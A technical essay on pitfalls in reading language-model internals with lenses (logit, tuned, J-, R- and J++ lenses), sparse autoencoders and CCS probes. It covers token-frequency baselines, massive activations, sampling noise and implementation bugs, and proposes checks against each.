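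Whether common tokens have longer vectors depends on the model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the longest vectors tend to be rare. They include many "glitch tokens", odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that hardly occurred in training. Vector length therefore pushes rare tokens up the list, while the bias pushes common ones up. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that early in OLMo-1B's training, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their sample of English, then fell for the most common tokens. This mostly fits Nanda's guess, which the GPT-2 result contradicts. Outsiders can't measure Claude's vectors, but they can easily check those of any open model on which they repeat the multilingual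 test.

Before comparing the lengths of token vectors, one should subtract the mean vector and multiply by $\gamma$. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing in the ranking, so a component that all the vectors share does not affect it. That shared component is substantial in GPT-2 small, where the average cosine similarity between a token's vector and the mean vector is 0.518. Subtracting the mean in this model slightly weakens the link between length and rarity but does not remove it.

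### The score of a list that reads nothing

How good a rank can frequency alone produce? Zipf's law, a rough regularity of natural text, gives an estimate. It holds that the $r$-th commonest token has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. Over GPT-2's vocabulary of $N = 50{,}257$ tokens,

$$p(r) = \frac{1}{r\,H_N}, \qquad H_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{i} \approx \ln N + 0.577 = 11.40$$

Now take a lens that ignores the activation and always lists the vocabulary in order of frequency. The correct token's rank in this list is just its frequency rank $r$. The median rank $m$ is therefore the point at which the $m$ commonest tokens account for half of all text:

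$$\frac{H_m}{H_N} = \frac{1}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; \ln m + 0.577 \approx 5.70 \;\Rightarrow\; m \approx e^{5.12} \approx 170$$

The same distribution gives the other common scores.

| | Random order | Frequency order |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank | 25,129 | about 170 |
| Top-1 hit rate | 0.002% | 8.8% |
| Top-10 hit rate | 0.02% | 26% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.0002 | 0.14 |

Here, a fixed list of tokens, the same for every prompt, gives a median rank of 170 out of 50,257. A median rank that good is therefore not strong evidence by itself that a lens has found something.

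These figures are illustrative, since real text only roughly follows Zipf's law. In the Wikipedia counts by Gupta and colleagues, the 100 most common tokens cover about 39 to 45 percent of the text, and the 1,000 most common cover 60 to 65 percent. The formula gives 45 and 66 percent. Interpolating between their figures gives a median rank between 180 and 330.

The choice of targets matters more than the shape of the curve. Many tests, including the GPT-2 replication's Metric A, use the model's own top prediction as the target, and those predictions are more concentrated on common tokens than text is. The ten most common tokens made up about a third of Pythia-6.9B's top predictions on Wikipedia passages, compared with a quarter of the tokens in the passages. A constant list would therefore score better on such a test than on real next tokens, so 170 is too lenient a threshold for judging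 a lens on it.

Plain token frequency is less of a problem in tests on hidden intermediates, because a word like "France" sits well down any general frequency list. But if a test set of 50 questions has only a dozen different targets, a constant ranking of those targets would still score very well. The safest approach is to build the constant ranking from one half of the test set's targets and score it on the other half, using the same metric as for the lens.

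The text used to count token frequencies matters too. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, counted how often each token appeared among a model's ten likeliest next tokens. For Pythia-6.9B on a sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, the counts of the most repeated tokens correlated at 0.71 with frequencies in that sample but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books. Fine-tuning also changes which frequencies are relevant. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between its bias term and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

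A constant list is only the simplest baseline. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that a word's frequency, its probability after the preceding few words and its similarity in meaning to the context together explain up to 98 percent of the variance in the probabilities models give to words. An early activation mostly contains the current token, so a lens could score well on early activations by returning whatever usually follows that token. Such a lens would beat every constant ranking without revealing anything about multi-step reasoning.

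### Do early layers guess common words?

The tuned lens and the logit lens give opposite results for a model's first few layers. Gupta and colleagues gave four open models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top token at each layer. Under the tuned lens, more than 75 percent of the top tokens at Pythia-6.9B's first layer were among the ten most common, and almost 80 percent of those tokens had changed by the final layer. They conclude that models begin with a statistical guess and refine it as they take in more context. Under the logit lens, the early layers were instead full of tokens from outside the thousand most common.

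The logit lens result is easy to discount because tokens outside the top thousand make up 98 percent of a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, so a random list would look much the same. The paper itself makes this point and describes the logit lens as unable to decode early layers.

But the tuned lens could produce its result even if the model contains no guess. If the lens's map can extract nothing useful from an early activation, the best it can do is use the constant $b_\ell$ to return the average of the model's outputs, and the top token in that average is always a very common one. A tuned lens that used no information from the activation would put one of the ten most common tokens first on 100 percent of prompts. This is more than a theoretical worry, because in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the constant supplied nearly all of the tuned lens's early advantage over the logit lens.

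Gupta and colleagues anticipated this objection and offered three replies. One is that the tuned lens doesn't inflate common tokens, because it gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does. But training pushes the lens towards this match, and a lens that always returned the average output would match perfectly. Another is that a bias from training should appear at every layer, because the loss is the same throughout, whereas common tokens dominate only in early layers. That would be right if the loss always favoured common tokens, but if the lens defaults to them only when the activation is uninformative, we would expect the pattern they found.

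In their most direct reply, they retrained the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B after cutting the contribution of the token "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, so that "the" affected training about as much as a far less common token. The retrained lens still ranked "the" first very often in early layers, more often than any other token but one. This rules out a narrow version of the objection, that "the" ranks first because its own errors dominate the loss.

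The experiment doesn't settle the broader question, because it reduced the training weight of only one token, "the", and left the other very common tokens at full weight. If frequency lies along a direction that the unembedding vectors share, a map that learns to raise "of", "and" and the comma will raise "the" too. The retraining also didn't change the model's final normalisation and unembedding, which are known to encode frequency. A stronger version would reduce the weight of all the common tokens together, then check whether the lens still ranked them highly.

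The tuned lens results support the modest claim that early activations contain little that a linear map can use to predict the next token. The claim that the model itself promotes common tokens at that stage needs different evidence, such as whether removing the frequency direction from first-layer activations makes the final output favour common tokens less. The paper includes interventions, but they concern multiple-choice questions and other tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, the vectors were almost perpendicular to the frequency direction just before the model added its bias, which suggests that the frequency information came from the bias rather than the activation. This is only weak evidence against the stronger claim, because BERT is a different kind of model and they measured this at the end of the network.

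### Corrections and what they can wrongly remove

The most thorough way to remove a constant ranking is to average the lens's logits at each layer over many reference prompts and subtract that average from each readout. This removes both constant terms in the formula above, so it also works on models without a bias. However, it will remove any real content that the reference prompts share. If they all ask about capital cities, the correction will delete "city" and "capital" from every readout, so the prompts need to be varied and unrelated to the test. Subtracting the average also doesn't remove the part of the frequency effect that grows when the model is uncertain.

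A bigger problem is that the model's tendency to predict common words is often correct. Deleting $\beta$ from GPT-2 small more than tripled its perplexity, and no lens should be expected to outperform the model without it. So subtracting the bias, as the GPT-2 replication did, can test whether a lens responds to the prompt, but it is a poor test of next-token prediction.

A related correction scores each token by how much the activation raises its probability:

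$$\text{score}(t) = \log p(t \mid h) - \log p(t)$$

This measure, pointwise mutual information, overcorrects in favour of rare tokens. Suppose a lens raises "Paris" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, which gives a score of 3.9. A stray word fragment that goes from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 scores 4.6 and ranks above it, though it is not a better reading. The measure penalises common answers most. "The" has a frequency of about 5 percent, so even a probability of 90 percent would give it a score of only 2.9.

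The score also breaks down when $p(t)$ is zero. Nielsen and colleagues found tokens that models predicted constantly but that never appeared in the test corpus. For example, their book collection was all in lower case, so the capitalised "The" had a count of zero and would get an infinite score. Taking $p(t)$ from the lens's own average probabilities avoids this, but also removes whatever the lens outputs on every prompt.

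One way to correct for vector length is to divide each token's vector by its length. In GPT-2 small, the result depends on whether one subtracts the mean vector first. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that dividing by length alone nearly eliminates the correlation between the tokens' bias terms before and after the change, while subtracting the mean first preserves it. Dividing by length alone can therefore destroy frequency information that the model legitimately uses. Another option is to divide each token's logit by its standard deviation across prompts, but this magnifies noise in tokens whose logits barely vary.

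Frequency-matched distractors control for token frequency without changing the scores. The experimenter ranks "France" only against, say, 99 other tokens of similar frequency, so that chance gives a median rank of about 50. For GPT-2, a token's number in the vocabulary is a crude guide to its frequency, with a rank correlation of −0.725 in a sample of 9 billion tokens. Good distractors are hard to choose. If they are mostly word fragments, "France" may rank high just because it is a whole word. If they are all countries, the test can't show whether the lens has narrowed the answer to a country. The most common tokens have no others of similar frequency to be matched with. A good result also doesn't mean that a reader would notice the word, because the best of 100 matched tokens may still be at rank 3,000 in the full list.

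The main advantage of reporting results by frequency band is that it discards no tokens. If results were split into the four bands from the Wikipedia study (the top 10 tokens, the next 90, the next 900 and the rest), a lens that merely favours common words would do well in the first band and badly in the last. But with only 60 prompts, two of the bands would contain about a dozen targets each, too few for a stable median. The bands also differ in more than frequency. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that words like "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs took until nearly layer 20. A lens that misses rare words at layer 10 may therefore be accurate, because the model may not have computed those predictions yet.

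The quickest check is to count how many different tokens come first across the test prompts, or how often each token appears in the top ten. A lens that ranks the same token first for every prompt is clearly picking up little that is specific to each prompt. But some repetition is normal, even in a model's own predictions. Nielsen and colleagues ran five models on 50,000 short passages from each of three collections, and every model had at least one token that appeared in its top ten for more than 10,000 of the passages in a collection. Newlines, commas, "and" and "the" were typical. On the Pile sample, Pythia's top prediction was right 39 percent of the time when it was one of these frequent tokens and 28 percent of the time when it was not, so filtering them out would discard some of the model's best predictions. A count of distinct top tokens is also hard to interpret without the model's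 own count on the same prompts, which is missing from the GPT-2 replication.

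## How outliers and small samples distort a fitted lens

A few very large values inside the model can make a lens return the same list for every prompt, just as common words can. These outliers distort both the activations that a fitted lens decodes and the derivatives that go into its average. They are easy to confuse with ordinary sampling noise because both can fill the top ranks with odd words. Fitting on more text reduces the noise but doesn't remove the outliers.

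### What one huge number does

Most coordinates of the residual stream hold modest values, but in many models a few outlier dimensions take far larger values, called massive activations, at certain token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reviews earlier work reporting that early feed-forward layers write these activations, mostly regardless of the input. They seem to serve the attention mechanism. A head's attention weights at each position must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A token with a massive activation, often the first in the sequence, provides a harmless target, called an attention sink. Models depend on this arrangement, and removing a single weight that produces a massive activation can badly damage the output.

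Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first is an outlier with a value of 200. The second is 3 when the prompt is about France and 0 otherwise, and the third does the same for Japan. A lens scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the activation. If the vector for "France" is (0, 1, 0), its score on a prompt about France is 3. If the comma's vector is (0.02, 0, 0), its score is 4, so the comma ranks first. It also ranks first on a prompt about Japan, because the outlier hasn't changed. The cosine similarity between the two activations is 0.9998, even though the parts that encode the countries are perpendicular.

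Outliers can also distort an average. Suppose one entry of the Jacobian is 1 at 127 positions of a 128-token sequence and −500 at the first position. The mean is −2.9, which has the wrong sign for every position but the first. Fitting on more sequences leaves the mean at −2.9, because each new sequence has the same outlier at its first position. Early positions also contribute more terms to the J-lens than late ones, because Anthropic's code sums each position's effects on itself and all later positions. In a 128-token sequence, the first token contributes 128 derivatives and the last contributes one.

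A magnitude threshold is even more vulnerable. If one row of a matrix has entries in the hundreds and the rest have entries near 1, a strict threshold keeps only that row. Multiplying any activation by the thresholded matrix then gives a vector with a single nonzero coordinate. After normalisation, only the sign of that coordinate can vary, so the lens returns one of two word lists, whatever the prompt. Something similar probably happened in *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, where thresholding left a lens that returned mostly commas and spaces.

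The usual precaution is to leave the first few positions out of the fit, but how well this works depends on the model. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance in a model's activations along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). One outlier coordinate can make this share large. If a coordinate is 3,000 at one position in 128 and zero at the rest, while 1,000 other coordinates have a variance of 1 each, that one coordinate accounts for 98.6 percent of the total. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 had 97 percent of the variance, and leaving out the first position reduced this to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7 percent, so that model presumably has massive activations at other positions too.

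PC1's share of the variance also changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94 percent at layers 3 and 12 but 11 percent at the final layer. The model's unembedding therefore normally receives vectors without a dominant direction, but a logit lens on a middle layer applies it to vectors that have one.

### High-gain channels in GPT-2 medium

An engineer fitted the J-lens on GPT-2 medium, mainly to find out how much it would cost to run, but also looked into why it did worse than the logit lens. The engineer broke the fitted matrix into channels. Each channel takes the part of the activation along one direction, multiplies it by a number (the gain), and writes the result along another direction. The dominant channels had about ten times the gain of the residual pathway, the part of the matrix that passes the activation through unchanged, and they favoured grammar and punctuation over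 content words.

The engineer had already excluded the first 16 positions of every sequence from the fit, so attention sinks at the start of the text can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the matrix also matters, since capturing 90 percent of its variance took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 channels, depending on the layer. One therefore can't simplify the matrix much without losing a lot of it.

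The engineer's correction was to add a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$(J_\ell + \lambda I)\,h_\ell = J_\ell h_\ell + \lambda h_\ell$$

The second term is the vector that the logit lens decodes. The result is the J-lens when $\lambda$ is zero and the logit lens when $\lambda$ is very large, because normalisation cancels the size of $\lambda$. In between, the correction weakens the dominant channels relative to the rest. In the simplest case, adding $\lambda = 10$ to a channel gain of 10 and a pathway gain of 1 gives 20 and 11, so their ratio drops from 10 to about 1.8.

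The engineer scored the lenses on next-token faithfulness, which measures how well a lens agrees with the model's own next-token prediction. The score rose with $\lambda$ at every layer. At layer 12, the corrected lens scored 0.294 and the logit lens scored 0.275.

Most of that improvement is weak evidence about the J-lens, because the logit lens scored better on this metric and mixing more of it in should raise the score. At layer 12, however, the mixture beat the logit lens, which suggests that the Jacobian contributed something useful. The score there must peak at some finite $\lambda$, since it has to return to 0.275 for very large values. The engineer doesn't say how they chose $\lambda$ or whether they set aside separate prompts for scoring. If they tried several values on the scoring data and then reported the best layer, either choice could have picked out a lucky result.

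The quality results also rest on one metric and, in places, on only 32 samples, as the engineer warns. The two scores match 47 and 44 out of 160, which would fit counting hits among the top five words on 32 prompts. That is only a guess about the scoring, but if it's right, the advantage is three words. A better test would choose $\lambda$ on one half of the prompts and score the lens on the other half. It would also include hidden intermediates such as "France", because a correction that helps with the next word could easily make the lens worse at finding them.

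### How many prompts are enough

Even without outliers, a lens fitted on a finite sample contains noise. Nobody knows the true average Jacobian $J^*$, so the engineer estimated the noise by splitting the text into two halves with no overlap and fitting a lens on each:

$$J_A = J^* + E_A, \qquad J_B = J^* + E_B, \qquad J_A - J_B = E_A - E_B$$

Subtracting the lens fitted on one half of the data from the lens fitted on the other cancels the unknown $J^*$ and leaves only the difference between their errors. If the two errors are independent and about the same size, this difference is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either one. The average of the two lenses has an error about half the size of the difference, so its noise can be estimated without extra fitting if the two lenses are saved separately.

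On GPT-2 medium, the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so cutting it to a quarter takes 16 times as many prompts. Layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about 1,000 prompts to match layer 20's error with 62. The engineer agrees with Anthropic that about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens, but how many are enough depends on which layer one wants to read. The early layers are the noisiest, which is awkward because the J-lens is supposed to improve most on the logit lens there.

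However, the two halves can agree even when the lens is wrong. In the earlier example with an entry of −500 at the first position, both halves would give exactly −2.9, so the measured noise would be zero. A coding error that affects both halves would also go unnoticed. The engineer points out that if the later layers do something no matrix can reproduce, adding prompts will eventually stop reducing the error, because the lens is a linear map.

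The square-root law can help diagnose outliers because it assumes that no small group of sequences dominates the average. If a handful have enormous derivatives, the error falls irregularly and can jump when one of them enters the sample. Plotting the error against the number of prompts would have been an easy check in the failed GPT-2 replication, where the ranks appeared to get worse with five times the data.

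### The R-lens changes the derivative

One response to a poor average is to change what is averaged. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a lens fitted like the J-lens, but with three altered rules for computing derivatives. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs, and they don't change the model's own calculations.

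The most important problem concerns normalisation, which discards a vector's length. If an activation $h$ grows by 1 percent, the next layer's contribution stays the same, so the exact derivative of that contribution along $h$ is zero. A lens multiplies the Jacobian by $h$, so if only one layer were left and the Jacobian came from the same prompt, the J-lens would pick up nothing from that layer and would give the same readout as the logit lens. In a real lens, with many layers and an average over other prompts, the cancellation is only partial. The R-lens avoids the cancellation by treating the length as a constant when it takes the derivative.

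The R-lens's other two rules apply to the feed-forward layers. Many current models use the function $z\,\sigma(z)$ there, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1, and one rule holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed. These layers also multiply two branches together. A 1 percent rise in both branches raises the product by about 2 percent, so ordinary derivatives count the product twice. The other rule corrects this by halving each branch's share.

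With these changes, the R-lens no longer measures the average effect of a tiny push, so experiments are needed to show that its directions affect what the model does.

The R-lens was tested on five kinds of prompt: two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, passages that evoke an unnamed idea, misspelled words and the first halves of rhyming couplets. The first two kinds included only questions that the model could answer. The tests measured how often the target word was among the top ten at each layer, then averaged over layers. The R-lens showed no advantage on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token). It did better on all the other models tested, and the gap grew with size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters.

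Much of this advantage comes from finding words at earlier layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. Averaging over layers gives the R-lens credit for every layer in between, although a reader who checked every layer would find the word with either lens. The team accepts that the R-lens is mainly useful for following a computation through the layers, and less so for detecting whether a concept is present. There are exceptions, such as the word "Verona", where the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5 and the J-lens never put it in the top thousand.

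Sample size may also contribute to the gap. One released set of matched lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, contains both kinds fitted on 25 prompts. If the square-root law carries over from GPT-2 medium, those lenses have more than six times the noise of a lens fitted on 1,000 prompts. The altered rules might help only by making the derivatives less noisy, in which case fitting the J-lens on more data would close the gap.

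To get causal evidence, the team took 30 two-step questions and removed the hidden intermediate's direction from the activation at the second-to-last token. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the removal, and had another model grade them. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit lens directions. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the team changed only the first half of the layers.

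This is fairly good evidence that the R-lens finds something the model uses. However, the team doesn't report removing R-lens directions for unrelated words. If R-lens directions overlapped more with an outlier dimension, removing any of them would do more damage, whichever word it stood for.

### The J++ lens discards clusters

Another response is to decide which positions deserve a place in the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the J-lens. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian $J_k$ to each cluster and combines them with weights $w_k$:

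$$J = \sum_k w_k J_k$$

The ordinary J-lens is the special case in which each cluster's weight equals its share of the positions. The J++ lens learns the weights instead, which in practice mostly means discarding clusters that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters spurious tokens out of the final list. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it brings up the model's intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

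Discarding noisy clusters makes sense if the noise comes from attention sinks. But the result is still one matrix per layer, and people will apply it at every position, even though it was fitted only on derivatives from the positions that were kept. Reporting the score for each cluster, along with the share of positions discarded, would show whether the lens still fails at the discarded positions, which an average score could hide. As with $\lambda$, a good score means less if the questions used to learn the weights resemble the ones used for scoring.

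Filtering tokens can raise a score without improving the matrix. Suppose "France" is at rank 14 and eight of the tokens above it are fragments. Removing them moves "France" to rank 6, so the prompt now counts as a top-ten hit. The same filter would help the J-lens on that prompt too, so a fair comparison would apply it to every lens or to none. The filter also makes failures harder to notice. A top ten full of fragments shows that the lens has failed at this position, but a filtered list of real words looks meaningful even if the words are just as arbitrary.

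Deciding which tokens are spurious is also hard. The R-lens team counts the Chinese word for "locking" as a "trash token" but treats the Chinese for "of color" as a sensible readout, because it appeared just after the word "color". They judged each token against its prompt, which isn't possible with a fixed list of banned tokens. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't always tell noise from unfamiliar content, so a filter may remove some of both.

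*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite approach, which is to build the lens from only the largest derivatives and treat the rest as noise. It reports that the largest derivatives occur where a position affects itself and along lines where one position affects, or depends on, many others. Such a line could come from a word like "Jordan" that matters to the whole passage, but an attention sink could also produce one. Size alone can't distinguish the two, so this method risks keeping the same positions that the J++ lens tries to discard.

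### The same confound in feature rankings

Massive activations also distort rankings produced by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a large learned dictionary. To rank these features by importance, researchers often set each one to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Delisle and Tan found that the most important features were the least reliable in seven of ten models.

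They trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of each model, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and, by default, five random seeds per model. Each SAE could use at most 64 features per token, a design called TopK. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In the five most affected models, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important features recurred, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all features. The table shows eight of the ten models and results for ReLU + ℓ1, an older SAE design that penalises large feature values.

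| Model | Variance along PC1 | Top 50 that recur, TopK | Top 50 that recur, ReLU + ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10% | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

Delisle and Tan's explanation is that a TopK SAE can build PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose it has to reproduce the vector (100, 0), where the first coordinate lies along PC1 and the second holds content. It could use one feature, (1, 0), with a value of 100, or two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), with values of 83.3 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Both are exact, so the random start determines which one a run finds. But setting one feature of the pair to zero leaves (50, ±66.7),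 which adds a large error to the content coordinate. The feature then ranks as very important, although it represents no content.

There is good evidence for this explanation. Delisle and Tan reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage in four models by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1. The explanation also predicts that penalizing large values should help, since the pair needs a total of 167 where the single feature needs 100. On GPT-2, adding such a penalty to the TopK design raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or accuracy. However, 73 percent of the new top 50 were still partly aligned with PC1, so a ranking can be highly reproducible and still mostly reflect the outlier.

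PC1 also inflates the share of variance an SAE explains, which is the usual measure of its accuracy. If PC1 accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the unexplained share of the total. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside PC1.

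Delisle and Tan propose removing PC1 before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent, and reduced the error outside PC1 by up to 33.9 percent. For an existing SAE, one can instead exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4 percent of active features, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 recur.

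Part of the effect depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 feature's value with another of its typical nonzero values instead of zero, 83 percent of the top 50 recurred even without the correction. On Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5 percent recurred with the same change, so the ablation method can't explain the whole problem.

The corrected rankings are only somewhat more useful in practice. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features. With the original ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the PC1-aligned features raised the success rates to 9, 32 and 4 percent, respectively. On Gemma-2-2B, where the top features were already reproducible, the success rate was 64 to 65 percent with either ranking.

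## Implementation bugs and the tests that detect them

Common words and outliers can distort a lens even when its code is correct. Bugs can cause the same distortions, and the worst bugs produce a ranking that looks reasonable and give no error message.

The first public release of CCS had bugs of both kinds, obvious and silent. CCS, short for contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one per answer, and trains a small probe to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ by minimising

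$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one. The second stops the probe from answering 50 percent to everything.

*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists the errors. Some are harmless because they are obvious, such as a default option spelled "detaulf" and a command in the instructions that doesn't work. Others let the program run. The training loop was missing an indentation, which Python uses to decide which lines a loop repeats. If the update step falls outside the loop over batches, for example, the probe learns only from the last batch of each pass. The linear probe also lacked a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Without it, the outputs meant to be probabilities can take any value, but the loss still reaches zero when they are 1 and 0, so training appears to work.

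The code also didn't scale the activations to equal variance by default, which matters a lot with even slight regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and another has one of 1. To get the same effect from the smaller coordinate, the probe needs a weight 100 times as large, and a penalty on squared weights is then 10,000 times as large. The probe will therefore rely more on outlier dimensions, whether or not they have anything to do with truth.

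The list has no accuracies from before and after the fixes, so it doesn't show how much any of these errors changed the published results. It also covers two versions of the code, a repository and a zip file, with different errors in each.

### Wrong layers, missing normalisation and wrong averages

Lens code reads the residual stream with a hook, a function that copies the vector at a chosen point in the model. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* at first copied the vector entering each block, whereas Anthropic's code copies the vector leaving it. Each matrix was therefore a correct Jacobian, but for the neighbouring layer. Its cosine similarity with a published lens was 0.96, high enough that the difference could be mistaken for noise.

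The similarity was probably too low to be explained by noise, though. Two lenses that the author fitted to the same Olmo checkpoint, on separate sets of 25 prompts, had a similarity of 0.987. The comparison is rough because the published lens was for a different model, but a similarity well below that is a reason to look for a bug.

Raw cosine similarity is also a very forgiving measure here. Every J-lens matrix contains the identity, so any two of them look alike. With a probe direction $v$,

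$$J^\top v = v + (J - I)^\top v$$

and the first term is the same for every lens. An untrained Olmo with random weights scored 0.509 against the fully trained model. After the author subtracted $v$ from both sides of the comparison, it scored 0.008.

*An exploration of the J-lens* compares the layers of the open model Gemma-4-31B by how similarly they write to the vocabulary. Its first attempt left out $\gamma$, the scaling factors in the final normalisation, which in this model shrink some coordinates about 30 times more than others. Without $\gamma$, a few coordinates with little effect on the logits dominated the comparison, and the resulting graph was plainly wrong. Putting $\gamma$ back restored the pattern that Anthropic had published for Claude. Normalising twice would cause the opposite problem, because $\gamma$ would apply twice and the 30-fold difference would become 900-fold.

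The author noticed the mistake because the graph looked wrong. This check works only if the researcher already knows what the right graph looks like, and it leads people to search harder for bugs when a result surprises them. The author later concluded that part of the familiar pattern was spurious too, at least in Gemma. The early layers looked alike mainly because their strongest directions spread a small push over a huge number of tokens, most of which never appear in ordinary text.

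The other three mistakes in the Olmo lenses concerned what goes into the average. The reference conventions use the penultimate layer as the target, leave out the last position of each prompt as well as the first few, and average within each prompt before averaging across prompts. The conventions exclude the last position because it has no later positions to affect, so its sum contains only its effect on itself, which is close to the identity. Averaging over all positions at once gives long prompts more weight than short ones.

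These conventions vary even among lenses that follow Anthropic's code. The Olmo lenses skip the first four positions, while *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* skips 16 and uses the final block as its target. Someone who compared matrices from these lenses without matching the settings could easily mistake the difference for a bug.

CCS had a position error too. For the model GPT-J, the code in the zip file added a space and an end-of-text token to the prompt when it should have added nothing. A probe that reads the last position would then read the activation at the added token instead of at the end of the statement.

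### Rounding errors and silent zeros

A finite-difference check usually pushes the activation both ways along a direction $v$:

$$Jv \approx \frac{F(h + \varepsilon v) - F(h - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

*JLence*, a reimplementation of the J-lens for Qwen and Gemma models on a Mac, found that a smaller step $\varepsilon$ gave a worse estimate on Gemma-2-9b, although it would give a better one in exact arithmetic. The error was 0.5 percent with a step of 0.1, 7 percent with 0.01 and 33 percent with 0.001.

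The cause was rounding. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, so near one million the closest two that a computer can store are 0.0625 apart. Suppose $F$ is about one million and its true derivative is 50:

| Step | True difference between the two runs | Largest rounding error | Error as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0625 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0625 | 6% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 63% |

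These numbers are invented, but they give much the same pattern. Larger models tend to have larger activations, so they need larger steps. *JLence* used a step of 0.01 for the smaller models.

The J-lens matrices were unaffected because backpropagation computes them without subtracting two large numbers. But *JLence* also uses finite differences to get readouts with less compute in some experiments, where a bad step size would have corrupted the results as well as the check.

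Trying several step sizes can help distinguish the possible causes of the error. If the error grows as the step shrinks, the cause is rounding. If it shrinks with the step, the cause is the network's curvature, which a linear estimate ignores. An error that stays about the same at every step size suggests that the derivative code is wrong. Double precision makes these causes easier to distinguish because it reduces rounding error.

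*JLence* also works around a bug in PyTorch's support for Apple GPUs, where some functions for computing Jacobians can silently return zeros. It computes the Jacobian one row at a time instead and checks the result against finite differences, which would show a 100 percent error if the matrix were all zeros.

A lens whose matrix is all zeros might still score well. On GPT-2, the lens would pass a zero vector to the final normalisation, which would return its constant $\beta$. The lens would then rank the vocabulary roughly by frequency, which can score well on ordinary text. In a model with no $\beta$, every token would get a logit of exactly zero. Many scripts compute a target's rank by counting the tokens with a higher logit, so they would put every target at the top rank and give the lens a perfect score.

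### Correct answers that look wrong

Tokenizers usually have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and they split some words into pieces. A Qwen3 chat model may begin the answer "Strawberry" with the token "S", and a script that checks only the first token will mark it wrong. End-of-turn markers can also appear in the decoded answer and cause an exact match to fail. It is safer to decode the whole first word, strip the markers and accept the word with or without the space.

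Mistakes like these can do more damage in a lens test than in an ordinary quiz. Tests on hidden intermediates often keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, so a grading error silently discards good questions and also makes the model look less capable than it is. Scoring the lens's target needs the same care. If a script checks "France" both with and without a leading space and keeps the better rank, a random ordering has almost twice the chance of a top-ten hit, so any baseline has to be scored the same way.

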